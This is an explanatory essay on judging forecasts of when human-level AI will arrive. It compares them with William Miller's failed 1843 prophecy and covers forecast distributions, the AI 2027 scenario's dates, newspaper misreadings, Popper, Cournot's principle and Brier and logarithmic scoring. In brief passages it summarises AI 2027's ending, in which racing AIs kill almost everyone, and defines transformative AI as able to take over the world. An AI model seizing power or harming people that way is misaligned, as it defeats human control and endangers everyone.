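# AI arrival forecasts and failed prophecies: how to judge dates, probabilities and missed predictions

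## What date prophecies and forecast distributions are

AI arrival forecasts are estimates of when machines will match or exceed people at intellectual work. Computer scientists began publishing them in the 1950s, and many of the years they named have passed without such machines. Many forecasters now spread probabilities over a long run of years instead of naming one. Critics doubt that this changes much, and think people who expect human-level AI soon still behave like the followers of a failed prophet.

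William Miller, a farmer and Baptist preacher in upstate New York, concluded from the prophetic books of the Bible that Christ would return "about the year 1843". Some who accepted his reasoning found that too vague, so, as Sylvester Bliss recounts in *Memoirs of William Miller* (1853), Miller published a list of sixteen beliefs. In the last, he declared himself "fully convinced" that Christ would come between March 21, 1843 and March 21, 1844. On New Year's Day 1843 he told believers that this was the last year of Satan's reign on earth. Christ did not return in that period, or on October 22, 1844, a later date his followers adopted.

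Daniel Kokotajlo is a former OpenAI researcher and a co-author of *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario of rapid AI progress. The philosopher Toby Ord, in Forethought's *Broad Timelines*, describes the forecast that Kokotajlo held in early 2026 for AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The likeliest single year was 2028, yet Kokotajlo gave only a 27% chance of arrival by then. The even-odds date was 2030. He put a 10% chance on arrival within about a year, and another 10% on a wait of more than 25 years. Ord also divides the forecast by American presidential terms: 28% for the current one, 35% for the next, 13% for the one after that and 24% for everything later. A policymaker who took all this in, Ord imagines, would answer that Kokotajlo has no idea when it will happen. Ord thinks that is a pretty good summary, though it undersells the information in the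 numbers. (Kokotajlo has since moved his estimates earlier.)

Miller's prediction fits the same format, with 100% inside one twelve-month window and 0% everywhere else, which makes it a dated prophecy. Many public statements about AI fall somewhere between Miller's and Kokotajlo's. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in February 2025 that AI resembling a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" would arrive possibly by 2026 or 2027 and "almost certainly no later than 2030". "Possibly" commits Amodei to very little, but "almost certainly" puts nearly all the probability before a fixed date. Someone has to make such a statement precise before anyone can check it. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* gives a working definition of "powerful AI" before assigning a probability of around 6% to Anthropic's early-2027 date.

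### The events people forecast

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches capable humans across nearly all cognitive work, but forecasters define it differently. Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* quotes OpenAI's charter, which describes "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". It also reports a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft made the test whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, uses "AGI" for the much higher standard in his forecast above, parity with *top* experts. Ord prefers to forecast "transformative AI", loosely an AI that could take over the world if its goals were bad and that is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress.

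Ord disagrees with commentators who conclude that the word "AGI" is useless. He compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside. Hikers in the valley can see the cloud clearly and plan for it, for instance by bringing ropes, but once they are in the mist they can argue for an hour about whether they have entered it. On Ord's account, the argument about AGI has already begun. *Nature* published a piece in February 2026 contending that existing systems qualify as AGI. Two people who made the same forecast could therefore disagree today about whether it has come true.

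Superintelligence is AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. Muehlhauser (2016), a study of past AI forecasts for the Open Philanthropy Project, traces the idea through the writings of the mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 defined an "ultraintelligent machine" as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In 1959, Good had predicted that people would set a good enough machine to designing a better one, starting an "explosion" in which all the problems of science and technology would pass to machines. Later writers call this an intelligence explosion. The singularity is a broader notion, a predicted point at which machine intelligence transforms the world faster than people can follow. The futurist Ray Kurzweil puts it in 2045. AGI, superintelligence and the singularity could arrive years apart, so a date predicted for one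 does not apply to the others.

### Reading a distribution

A forecast distribution assigns probabilities to possible arrival dates, including "never". The probabilities must add up to 100%. The figures in this table are invented.

| Arrival of AGI | Chance of arrival in this period | Chance of arrival by its end |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 14% | 20% |
| 2029 | 12% | 32% |
| 2030 | 10% | 42% |
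| 2031 | 8% | 50% |
| 2032 | 6% | 56% |
| 2033–2040 | 20% | 76% |
| 2041–2060 | 12% | 88% |
| After 2060 | 7% | 95% |
| Never | 5% | – |

The mode is the single most likely year, here 2028. (The row for 2033–2040 has a higher percentage, but it covers eight years, at 2.5% each.) The median is the date by which arrival is 50% likely, here the end of 2031. The tail is the long range of late dates, each with a low probability. In this example, there is a 24% chance that AGI comes after 2040 or not at all. Forecasters often also quote an 80% interval, which leaves out the earliest 10% and the latest 10% of the probability. In the table, it runs from 2028 to some time after 2060. An average date can't be calculated if "never" has any probability.

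The mode and the median differ because the distribution is lopsided. AGI cannot arrive in the past, so the distribution has little room on the early side and no limit on the late side. This forecaster expects even the most likely year in the table to end without AGI, and gives that outcome an 80% chance.

Comparing forecasts over time can mislead if one date is a mode and the other is a median. A forecaster who mentions 2028 (the mode) one year and 2031 (the median) the next will seem to expect AGI three years later than before, even if the forecast distribution has not changed. In *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (January 2026), the AI Futures Project complained that *The Washington Post* had made this mistake with the group's forecasts by comparing an old mode with Kokotajlo's new median.

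Forecasters usually publish a few cumulative probabilities rather than a full table, and the reader has to work out the rest. In 2021 Holden Karnofsky, then a prominent AI forecaster, gave transformative AI a more than 10% chance by 2036, about 50% by 2060 and about two-thirds by 2100, which leaves roughly a third for after 2100 or never. Some forecasts also carry a condition. In the AI Futures Project's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Brendan Halstead gives 60% by January 2030 and 80% by January 2035 for an "Automated Coder", meaning that the leading AI company would rather lose its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Those figures assume that development goes as fast as is technically feasible, so if governments slowed it down, a late arrival would not by itself show that the forecast was wrong.

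People tend to leave out all this detail in conversation. Ord writes that academics may hope listeners will take a named year as a median, but most people take it as the point when they can start complaining that the event hasn't happened. Forecasters sometimes encourage this reading. In November 2026 the AI Futures Project (2026) titled an update "Looks Like the Intelligence Explosion Will Happen in 2027 After All".

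### Three claims inside one charge

People who liken AI forecasters to Miller usually make several accusations at once. There are at least three, and each needs its own test, because a forecaster could be guilty of any one without being guilty of the others.

One complaint is that nothing could show the forecasts to be wrong. Suppose the forecaster in the table reaches January 2029 and there is no AGI. The most likely year has passed, but the forecaster can reply that the forecast gave this outcome an 80% chance. The forecaster can give the same reply in January 2032, with a 50% chance, and in January 2041, with a 24% chance. Miller could not reply this way when his date passed. *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* (Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu, 2025) makes a similar complaint about arguments that AI will destroy humanity, not about arrival dates. For arrival dates, whether the complaint holds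 depends on whether anyone can grade a stated probability once the outcome is known. Statisticians have formulas for this, called scoring rules.

Another claim is that the predicted dates always recede, so that AGI stays about as far off as ever. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of AI forecasts, seized on one such revision in *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. Checking this claim requires a series of forecasts by the same person, for the same milestone, in the same statistic. Moving a date back can be reasonable, just as someone who expects a train by noon should start expecting it later if it doesn't come. It would be much worse if the dates slipped by about a year every year whatever the news, because the forecaster could then have foreseen each revision and should have made it already.

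The remaining accusation concerns what forecasters do after a miss. *How I hope the EA community will respond to the AI bubble popping*, a post addressed to the effective altruism movement, accuses Kurzweil of having made many incorrect predictions and of having a strategy for dealing with them afterwards. Readers can check this kind of accusation by comparing the wording of the original prediction with the later explanation. An explanation can be good if the forecaster stated a condition in advance that then failed to hold, or learned something from the miss that changes the next forecast.

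Two of these accusations conflict. If no outcome could count against a forecast, the forecaster never has a miss to explain away. A critic who wants to make both accusations has to argue that the forecast was falsifiable when its author made it and that the author made it unfalsifiable later. This does happen with prophecies. Melton (1985), in *Spiritualization and Reaffirmation*, a study of American religious groups, observes that a prophecy of a visible event on a stated date is falsifiable, and that believers reinterpret it as predicting an invisible event, which cannot be falsified, only after the date has passed.

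### Why the charge matters

Ord worries that a named year will pass without the predicted event, and that the public will then dismiss everyone who mentioned it, along with their wider community. Marcus, one of the sharpest critics of such dates, has a similar fear. In *How AGI-is-nigh doomers own-goaled humanity*, he warns of a boy-who-cried-wolf situation "when true AGI does arrive", which shows that he still expects AGI.

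A good deal of moral argument also depends on the dates. Some philosophers and AI researchers hold that the present is an unusually decisive time, sometimes called a "hinge of history". They argue, roughly, that people will at some point build AI that transforms the world, that choices made around that moment will settle much of what comes after, and that the moment is near. They conclude that people alive now have far more influence over the long-run future than their ancestors had or their descendants will have. The claim that the moment is near is an arrival forecast. If the date is 2300 instead, the rest of the reasoning may still hold, but the influence belongs to people who have not been born yet.

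The case for acting now does not require certainty like Miller's. Ord's median for transformative AI is 2038, with an 80% interval that runs from 3 to 100 years away, and in an August 2026 interview with Robert Wiblin he would not rule out arrival within nine months. A spread that wide supports only the claim that this decade may well be the decisive one, but Ord thinks that is enough to act on. A mayor who hears that the local volcano has a 20% chance of erupting next year should not carry on as if it won't. Ord and Kokotajlo already say that early AGI is uncertain, so a critic who shows this does little to weaken their case. Showing that their probabilities are meaningless would weaken it much more, because the case rests on them.

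Earlier generations were also sure that they lived at the turning point, and they were wrong. Melton writes that millennial groups typically see history as reaching its culmination or taking a decisive turn in the immediate future, and see themselves as key individuals in it. Miller called 1843 the "year of years". The journalist Will Douglas Heaven places belief in AGI in this tradition in an essay excerpted in Genetic Literacy Project's *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025). He writes that every age has believers who are convinced they will witness a before and an after. He quotes the philosopher Shannon Vallor, who recalls that people announced a computer age and then an internet age before this one.

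The resemblance between AI forecasts and failed prophecies is a fair reason to start out sceptical. It cannot settle whether AGI will come by 2030 or 2040, because that depends on the machines and the people building them, not on the fervour of believers. Miller was wrong because Christ did not return in the stated year, and his followers would have been just as fervent had he been right. Muehlhauser reports a more useful form of the suspicion, the view that AI has been over-hyped repeatedly and that today's projections are therefore probably too optimistic as well. Readers can check that track record.

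To tell a forecaster from a person with unshakeable faith, one has to check whether they fixed in advance what would count as arrival, how their stated probabilities compare with what then happened, and whether and how they revised those probabilities after a year in which nothing came. The use of percentages is not enough to separate the two, because a person with unshakeable faith can also write down "27%".

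## Establishing exactly what was forecast

Judging a missed forecast starts with recovering what the forecaster wrote at the time: the event and its definition, the date, the probability attached to that date, and any conditions. It also requires the resolution criteria, the rule written in advance for deciding whether the event has happened. People tend to argue from memory instead, and they usually remember just the year. *AI 2027* is a useful example because it was published with much more detail than most forecasts, yet people still disagree about what it predicted.

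### The claims of April 2025

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* is a story, told in dated instalments, about a fictional company called OpenBrain. Early in 2027, OpenBrain's AIs almost fully automate coding. They speed up AI research, which produces better AIs, and within about a year the company has superintelligence. The story then splits into two endings. In one, the company keeps racing and its AIs kill almost everyone in 2030. In the other, it slows down for a few months and its AIs turn out to be safe. *AI 2027* gives its goal as "predictive accuracy", so it is fair to treat it as a forecast.

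A story has to happen in a particular year, though, and the authors did not agree on one. In the discussion of the LessWrong post *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, one of them quotes the first footnote on the scenario's front page, which called the year "something like our mode" and put the authors' median for AGI somewhat later. That author recalled that the front page did not give Kokotajlo's own median. The AI Futures Project later listed the April 2025 medians for AGI (in the group's demanding sense) as 2028 for Kokotajlo, the lead author, and 2031 for Eli Lifland, another of the authors. A median in 2028 means that Kokotajlo put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 below 50%.

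Lifland said in AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027*, a podcast interview from August 2026, that 2027 was close to Kokotajlo's median when the group began writing the scenario in early 2024. His median moved later while they worked, and moving the story to 2028 or 2029 would have taken a great deal of rewriting. At the launch, Scott Alexander, the blogger who rewrote the scenario to make it more engaging, wrote in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* that they had kept 2027 because it was still Kokotajlo's modal prediction, "and because it would be annoying to change".

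In the supplement *Timelines Forecast*, Lifland and Jurkovic (2025) predicted when the leading AI company would develop a "superhuman coder", an AI that can do any coding task the company's best engineer can, much faster and more cheaply. Their final estimates and those of three professional forecasters from FutureSearch were far apart.

| Forecaster | Median for a superhuman coder | 80% interval |
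| --- | --- | --- |
| Nikola Jurkovic | 2028 | 2026 to 2040 |
| Eli Lifland | 2030 | 2026 to after 2050 |
| FutureSearch (combined) | 2033 | 2027 to after 2050 |

These were "all-things-considered" figures, meaning the forecasters' own judgement after looking at the models. The models themselves gave earlier dates. With Lifland's inputs, their medians were 2027 and 2028. He added time because he thought the models might be confused or missing something. A critic could therefore accurately quote a median of 2027 from this document while a defender quoted 2033.

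The story also contains claims about speed and particular events, which can be wrong independently of the date. Its start date was roughly a mode, but the AI Futures Project described the pace of improvement during 2027, from AIs that can mostly do a research engineer's job to AIs that beat all humans at everything, as roughly its *median* guess. It thought a pace up to five times slower or faster was plausible. Many of the details were even less likely. Lifland told AXRP that the authors gave perhaps 10% or 20% to the specific goals they chose for the AIs, because any single guess about those goals would probably be wrong.

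He also pointed out a problem with building a story from the most likely event at each step. If something very strange has a 3% chance of happening each month, an author who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out every time. But over two years, the chance of at least one such event is about 52% (1 − 0.97²⁴), so a story without one is slightly less likely than a story with one. "The most likely scenario" can mean several things, and Lifland said the group had not worked out in much detail which one it was aiming for.

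### How far apart a mode, a median and a mean can be

Suppose a forecaster at the start of 2026 thinks that AGI is certain to come eventually, with a median wait of six years. The forecaster uses a lognormal distribution, a common choice for quantities that cannot be negative but might be very large. (Lifland and Jurkovic used lognormals for many of their inputs.) If the median wait is *m* and a number *σ* measures the spread, the peak of the curve is at *m* × e^(−σ²) and the average is at *m* × e^(σ²/2). With *m* = 6 years and *σ* = 1, the invented forecast comes out like this:

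| Summary of the forecast | Date | Chance of arrival by then |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Mode (peak of the curve) | March 2028 | 16% |
| Median | January 2032 | 50% |
| Mean (average) | November 2035 | 69% |

The three dates span more than seven years, and each correctly summarizes the same belief. The mean is so late because a few very long waits raise it. If the forecaster added 30 years to the slowest tenth of cases and changed nothing else, the mean would move three years later, but the mode and the median would not change.

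Real forecasts can be more lopsided than this. In August 2026 Lifland gave an Automated Coder, the group's newer coding milestone, a 10% chance by June 2027 and a 50% chance by January 2030. The chart in the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* shows his probability reaching 90% in October 2070. His 10% and 50% dates are about two and a half years apart, while his 50% and 90% dates are almost 41 years apart. Kokotajlo's median was November 2027, about two years before Lifland's, but his 90% date was April 2030, so they disagreed much more about the tail than their medians suggest.

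### The delay reported in January 2026

At the end of 2025 the AI Futures Project published a new forecasting model, and newspapers reported that Kokotajlo had put off the apocalypse. The Irish Examiner's *AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity* is typical. It has fully autonomous coding moving from 2027 to the early 2030s and gives 2034 as the new horizon for superintelligence. A reader who skimmed it would probably come away with a delay from 2027 to 2034. (The article does mention that 2027 had been a "most likely" guess and that some of the authors had longer timelines.)

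The AI Futures Project replied that several newspapers, including *The Guardian*, which ran an almost identical headline, had compared the group's old mode with the date the new model produces when every input is set to its median. That date is not necessarily the model's median date. A project with several stages, each of which might badly overrun, will usually take longer than the sum of the stages' typical durations, because at least one will probably overrun. To get a true median, a forecaster has to run the model many times with randomly drawn inputs and find the middle result.

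The newspapers also presented the forecast as Kokotajlo's view, although the group's website had produced it using Lifland's inputs, which were the default. It did not exactly match Lifland's view either. His considered date for an Automated Coder was about a year and a half later than the model's, and his date for AGI was about a year and a half earlier.

A like-for-like comparison uses medians for AGI given by the same person. Between April 2025 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median moved from 2028 to December 2030, roughly two and a half years later, and Lifland's moved from 2031 to January 2035, roughly three and a half years later. The journalists were right that the forecasts had moved later, but they overstated Kokotajlo's shift. The group admitted that it had not reported its old medians or its new mode very prominently, so I would not blame only the newspapers.

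### Whether the title was part of the forecast

Critics argue that busy officials read a title and a story, so a group that puts a year in its title is responsible for the year they remember, whatever a footnote says. Kokotajlo wrote in November 2025 that his estimate was now around 2030, which was the postponement Marcus announced. Marcus complained that the United States had built its policy around a fantasy, and reported that Sriram Krishnan, a senior policy adviser at the White House, was angry at having been misled.

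The authors' account gives this some support. Lifland told AXRP that they chose a story partly because it reaches a wide audience and feels more "pressing or real" than an abstract argument. They added a plainer note about the mode to the front page on November 22, 2025, more than seven months after the launch.

A year later they put 2027 in a title again. The title ends with "After All", which implies that the group had expected 2027 all along, the reading it had spent January correcting. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher", roughly an AI that a company would choose over a team of the world's best human researchers, would probably arrive during 2027. Their probabilities that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028 ranged from 35% to 65%. In *I don’t expect superintelligence in 2027*, Tadepalli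 (2026) quotes that range correctly but then condenses it to "In short, they predict superintelligence in 2027", although an author who gives 35% thinks such AI will probably not arrive before 2028.

Marcus has a good case about communication but a weaker one about accuracy, because Kokotajlo and Lifland had both put the chance of AGI by the end of 2027 below 50%, and so had no firm prediction to postpone. The record should also include Marcus's own claim, in the same post, that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". That claim has a deadline of January 2029 and no probability, which makes it closer to a dated prophecy than anything in the supplement.

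### How definitions change the risk of being wrong

A demanding definition of the event makes it more likely that early forecasts will prove wrong and late ones right. If forecasters leave the event undefined, it is hard to show that any forecast was wrong, as the dispute over whether AGI has already arrived illustrates.

A precise definition does not always help outsiders judge a forecast, however. Lifland and Jurkovic define a superhuman coder by numerical thresholds that only the AI company itself could check. Using 5% of its computing budget, the company must be able to run 30 times as many AI agents as it has human research engineers, and each agent must complete coding tasks 30 times as fast as the company's best engineer. The AI Futures Project now uses a different milestone, the Automated Coder, which depends on a choice between engineers and AI that no company is likely to face.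 The group says Lifland considers this a somewhat weaker milestone, so grading the April 2025 forecasts by the arrival of an Automated Coder would make early dates look more accurate than they were.

Even forecasts by the same person can be about different events. The AI Futures Project charts how Kokotajlo's median date for AGI has changed since 2018, but his 2020 statement was about a "point of no return", and his November 2023 statement was about automating 99% of fully remote jobs.

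Betting forces people to notice such gaps. One forecast discussed on Astral Codex Ten defined AGI as AI intelligent enough to do 90% of knowledge-work jobs, and gave it a 25% chance by 2027. A reader who wanted to bet against it asked for a clear definition of "knowledge work" and wanted jobs created by 2030 to count too. The reader also argued that employment should start to collapse in 2027 or 2028 if the forecaster was right. But even in the central scenario, the forecaster had allowed up to ten years between AI being able to do a job and AI actually having it, so losing a bet on employment would be weak evidence about whether the original 25% was right.

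Redwood Research also wanted Anthropic to predict what should happen on the way to "powerful AI". Such intermediate predictions let people check a forecast before its date arrives, and they make it harder to insist until the last month that everything is on schedule.

### The condition added in August 2026

The AI Futures Project adopted the condition that development goes as fast as is technically feasible only in August 2026. It admitted then that it had never been clear about whether it was predicting when AI milestones would actually arrive or when they would arrive if nobody slowed development down. Its supplementary materials implied that it was predicting actual arrival dates, but some of its forecasters had explicitly assumed no slowdown. It decided that all its forecasts from then on would assume full speed, and edited the materials to match.

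This helps because how fast the technology could move and whether governments will restrain it are separate questions, and an expert on one may know little about the other. It also means that the group's numbers are not plain predictions. Suppose a forecaster gives a milestone a 60% chance by 2030 at full speed, but sees a 30% chance of a serious slowdown, which would lower the milestone's chance to 20%. The overall chance is 0.7 × 60% + 0.3 × 20%, or 48%, so the forecaster expects the milestone by 2030 only if development continues at full speed.

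The condition also protects the forecaster only if AI arrives late, when the miss may not count at all. If AI arrives early even though the world held back somewhat, it would have arrived at least as early without that restraint, so an early arrival still counts against anyone who thought it very unlikely. Critics accuse this group of naming dates that are too early, so the condition protects it from that criticism.

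If a forecast assumes that the industry goes as fast as is technically feasible, a government ban or an agreed pause would clearly excuse a miss. But no industry ever goes that fast. Companies use computing power to serve customers, run out of money, wait for power stations and delay releases for testing, and a forecaster could blame any of these for a miss. The November 2026 update by Lifland and colleagues has a narrower condition, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown", which leaves less room for excuses, though people could still argue about "substantial". Lifland and colleagues also call for an industry-wide pause. That isn't dishonest, since people who warn of a danger usually hope to prevent it, but if companies took the advice, the forecast would go untested.

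A forecaster could make a forecast easier to judge by saying in advance what would count as a slowdown and how much delay it would explain. A six-month pause might excuse reaching a milestone six months late, or perhaps a year, but hardly ten years late.

The new condition should not be applied to older forecasts that lacked it. The record is unclear for the April 2025 supplement by Lifland and Jurkovic. Its current version assumes "no government or self-imposed slowdown", but both that version and an older copy, *Forecasting time to automated superhuman coders*, describe the final estimates as accounting for influences such as geopolitics. Many later changes to the supplement are dated, but the line about slowdowns is not, so an archived copy is needed to establish whether it was there from the start. If the original wording is ambiguous, the fair course is to score the forecast under both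 readings and publish both results.

### A checklist for recording a forecast

Most of these disputes would have been short if someone had filled in a record like this one on the day of publication. The right-hand column uses Lifland's superhuman-coder forecast as an example.

| What to record | Example |
| --- | --- |
| Who made the forecast, and when | Eli Lifland, April 2025; he corrected the late end of the interval four days after publication |
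| The event, with its full definition | The leading AI company develops a superhuman coder internally, by the 5% and 30-times thresholds |
| Probabilities by stated dates | 10% by 2026, 50% by 2030, 90% only after 2050 |
| The kind of estimate | Considered judgement; the two models gave medians of 2027 and 2028 |
| Conditions, and what would break them | No catastrophe, slowdown or major supply disruption, in the current wording; check an archived copy |
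| Who can decide whether it happened, and from what evidence | The company, from its own figures on staff, computing and speed; outsiders would need access |
| What should happen first | A score of 1.5 on RE-Bench, a test of AI research engineering, between September 2025 and January 2031 (80% interval) |
| Where the original wording is kept | A dated copy that the forecaster cannot edit |

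## Whether a probability forecast can be refuted

Lifland's April 2025 forecast of a superhuman coder is about as clear as such forecasts get, but it isn't obvious what could show it to be wrong, since he allowed for arrival dates as far apart as 2029 and 2045. Philosophers and statisticians faced the same difficulty with coins, gases and rain long before AI forecasts, and they found ways to test a stated probability. Their methods are hard to apply to AGI, though, because they mostly rely on repetition and AGI will arrive at most once.

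### Popper's problem

The philosopher Karl Popper held that a scientific theory must be falsifiable, meaning that it rules out something people could observe. But in *The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, Popper (1959) conceded that probability statements are "in principle impervious to strict falsification". Suppose someone claims that a coin lands heads half the time, and it then lands heads on every toss for an hour. Any sensible person would drop the claim, but the run does not contradict it, because a fair coin has a tiny chance of doing this. The claim even implies that such a run will turn up over enough tosses. More tosses don't settle the matter, because a stubborn believer can treat several unlikely runs as parts of one longer unlikely run.

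A single outcome can't contradict a probability strictly between 0% and 100%. A forecaster who gives AGI a 99% chance of arriving by 2030 has allowed that it might not. The outcome would contradict the forecast only if the forecaster had said 100% and AGI didn't arrive by then, or 0% and it did.

Whether a forecast can be refuted also depends on whether it has a deadline. Popper points out that nobody can falsify the claim that a tail will eventually follow a head if the tail may come after any number of tosses, but that limiting the number makes the claim testable. "AGI will arrive some day" has no deadline, so no year without AGI could count against it. A forecast distribution is better because it gives a probability of arrival by each date.

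Popper still thought probability statements had empirical content. Physicists used them with great success and knew well enough when to abandon one. He thought they did this by deciding to treat extremely improbable events as forbidden. Without some such decision, people could attribute anything to chance. They could say, for example, that particles really move at random, and that over a long enough history there is bound to be a period in which they happen to move as if gravity existed. Nobody could refute this, so Popper regarded it as useless. His rule was that scientists should never explain a reproducible regularity as an accumulation of accidents.

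Popper's rule covers only reproducible effects. If the molecules of a gas all drifted into one part of a container for a moment, he would not count the theory of gases as refuted, since a physicist could not make it happen again and might have observed it wrongly. He would count the theory as refuted if the same thing happened every time. The rule is sensible for gases, but it can't be applied to a forecast of AGI by 2027, because nobody can repeat the years from 2025 to 2027 to see how often AGI arrives.

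Popper also discussed single events, such as a particular man dying within a given period. The probability depends on whether he is counted as a member of his age group or of his occupation. It describes the group, and only the group's frequency can be tested. It is hard to say which group AGI belongs to. It could belong with technologies that engineers have predicted, milestones that AI researchers have predicted or, as critics would have it, ends of the world that preachers have predicted. The predictions in these groups have very different success rates.

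### Cournot's principle

Some mathematicians applied a bolder rule to single events, which holds that an event of very small probability, singled out in advance, will not happen. If it does, the theory that implied so small a probability has failed. Maurice Fréchet named the rule in 1949 after Augustin Cournot, who had argued a century earlier that a heavy cone balanced on its tip is mathematically possible but physically impossible. Shafer (2006), in *From Cournot's Principle to Market Efficiency*, recounts how several leading probability theorists of the early twentieth century considered the rule the only link between their mathematics and the world.

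Fréchet distinguished two forms of the principle. In the weak form, improbable events happen rarely over many trials. In the strong form, which is the only one useful for AGI forecasts, a particular improbable event will not happen on a particular trial.

The event must be "singled out in advance" because improbable things happen all the time. A winning lottery number is improbable, but it is no evidence that the draw was rigged. Similarly, a critic cannot refute a forecaster by observing afterwards that the exact course of events since 2025 had a one-in-a-million chance on the forecaster's view, because every exact course of events did. The critic has to name an event beforehand, such as "no AGI by the end of 2030". Even with this restriction, the principle is controversial. Shafer (2024) quotes Persi Diaconis and Brian Skyrms, who call it "a remarkably persistent fallacy".

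Applying Cournot's principle also requires deciding how small a probability must be to count as negligible. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon set practical certainty at 9,999 chances in 10,000. In the twentieth century, Émile Borel thought people could neglect a probability of one in a million in human affairs. By either standard, a miss would not refute a forecaster who gave AGI a 99% chance by 2030, and the forecasters who publish distributions are far less confident than that. The principle could therefore refute Miller and few others. Judging everyone else means grading their forecasts by degree instead of declaring them refuted or not refuted.

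### Scoring rules

Glenn Brier worked for the US Weather Bureau, where forecasters had an incentive to "play the system", that is, to predict whatever would earn them a good grade instead of what they expected. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed a grade that takes the incentive away. The form in common use is the one in University of Virginia Library's *A Brief on Brier Scores*. Write 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not, subtract that from the stated probability, and square the result. The Brier score is the average of these squares over all the forecasts. It is a penalty, so 0 is perfect and 1 is the worst possible. (Brier himself added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles every figure.)

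Written as a penalty, the logarithmic score is −ln(q), where q is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened. The penalty is 0 for someone who was certain and right, 0.69 for someone who gave the outcome a 50% chance, 2.3 for someone who gave it 10%, and infinite for someone who gave it no chance.

Both scores have a property that statisticians call strict propriety: forecasters get the best score they can expect by reporting what they really believe, and any other report does worse on average. For the Brier score, this takes one line of algebra. Suppose a forecaster believes that the probability is p but reports r. The event happens with probability p, which costs (1 − r)², and fails to happen with probability 1 − p, which costs r². The expected penalty is

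p(1 − r)² + (1 − p)r² = (r − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster can do nothing about p(1 − p), which comes from the uncertainty of the event itself. The other part, (r − p)², is zero if the forecaster reports r = p and positive otherwise. Someone who believes 40% expects a penalty of 0.24 for saying so, 0.28 for saying 60%, and 0.36 for saying 5%. With the logarithmic score, the expected penalty is −p ln(r) − (1 − p) ln(1 − r), and setting its slope to zero gives r = p again. (Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, treat scores as rewards, so in their terms honesty maximises the expected score. The only difference is the sign.)

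Some reasonable-looking formulas lack this property. If the penalty were the gap between forecast and outcome, without the square, the person who believes 40% would expect a penalty of 0.48 for saying 40% but only 0.40 for saying 0%, so the formula would encourage false certainty.

Propriety assumes that forecasters care about their average score. Those who dislike risk shade their answers towards even odds and those who enjoy it shade them towards the extremes, although Bickel (2007), in *Some Comparisons among Quadratic, Spherical, and Logarithmic Scoring Rules*, finds the distortion minor in many situations. A forecaster who thinks that nobody will care about old forecasts once AGI exists also has an incentive to give AGI a low probability, because people would only read the scores if it hadn't arrived.

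### Two forecasters and one deadline

Suppose forecaster A gives AGI a 40% chance by the end of 2027 and forecaster B gives it 5%, and suppose they agree on what would count. This is how they would do:

| Outcome | A's Brier penalty | B's Brier penalty | A's log penalty | B's log penalty | Likelihood ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No AGI by the end of 2027 | 0.16 | 0.0025 | 0.51 | 0.05 | 1.6 to 1 for B |
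| AGI by the end of 2027 | 0.36 | 0.9025 | 0.92 | 3.00 | 8 to 1 for A |

The likelihood ratio measures how much more probable one forecaster made the outcome than the other. B gave "no AGI" a 95% chance and A gave it 60%, so if AGI doesn't arrive, the ratio is 95/60, or about 1.6, in B's favour. If AGI does arrive, the ratio is 40/5, or 8, in A's favour. Subtracting one forecaster's log penalty from the other's gives the logarithm of the ratio. For "no AGI", 0.51 − 0.05 is 0.46, and e^0.46 is about 1.6. Gneiting and Raftery credit the log penalty to a 1952 paper by I. J. Good, who later wrote about ultraintelligent machines. Good called the logarithm of the likelihood ratio the "weight of evidence".

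If AGI doesn't arrive by the end of 2027, A's Brier penalty for forecasting 40% will be 64 times B's for forecasting 5%, but that ratio greatly exaggerates the evidence against A. Even if 40% were exactly right, AGI would fail to arrive 60% of the time, and B would score better each time. A reader who initially trusted A and B equally should go from 50% to only about 61% confidence in B after the miss.

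The evidence would accumulate if A and B could repeat the contest. After five independent misses at the same odds, the ratio would be 1.58 to the fifth power, or about 10 to 1 in B's favor. But with four misses and one arrival, A would be slightly ahead.

In a more recent article, Shafer proposes testing forecasters by betting against them at their own odds, with imaginary stakes that the tester must place before seeing the outcome. At A's odds, a ticket that pays $1 if there is no AGI costs 60 cents, and one that pays $1 if there is AGI costs 40 cents. Someone who shares B's opinion and has $100 might spend $95 on "no AGI" and $5 on "AGI". The bettor ends up with $158 if AGI does not come and $12.50 if it does. The money has then grown by a factor of 1.58 or shrunk by a factor of 8, and these factors are the likelihood ratios. In Shafer's scheme, a bettor who multiplies the stake by a large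 factor has discredited the forecaster. He sets no fixed threshold for "large", but turning $100 into $158 is surely not enough to discredit A.

A prophet who gave 100%, by contrast, receives an infinite logarithmic penalty for one miss, and no number of later successes can reduce it. The Brier penalty for the same miss is only 1. A forecaster who said 99% would have a log penalty of 4.6 and would trail B by 95 to 1.

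Amodei's "almost certainly no later than 2030" falls in between. If it means 95%, and 2030 ends without a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", a rival who said 50% will have given that outcome ten times the probability Amodei did. That single miss would hurt his record as much as five independent misses would hurt A's. Marcus, a sceptic, ruled out AGI in Trump's second term. If he literally meant 0%, AGI's arrival before January 2029 would also give him an infinite penalty.

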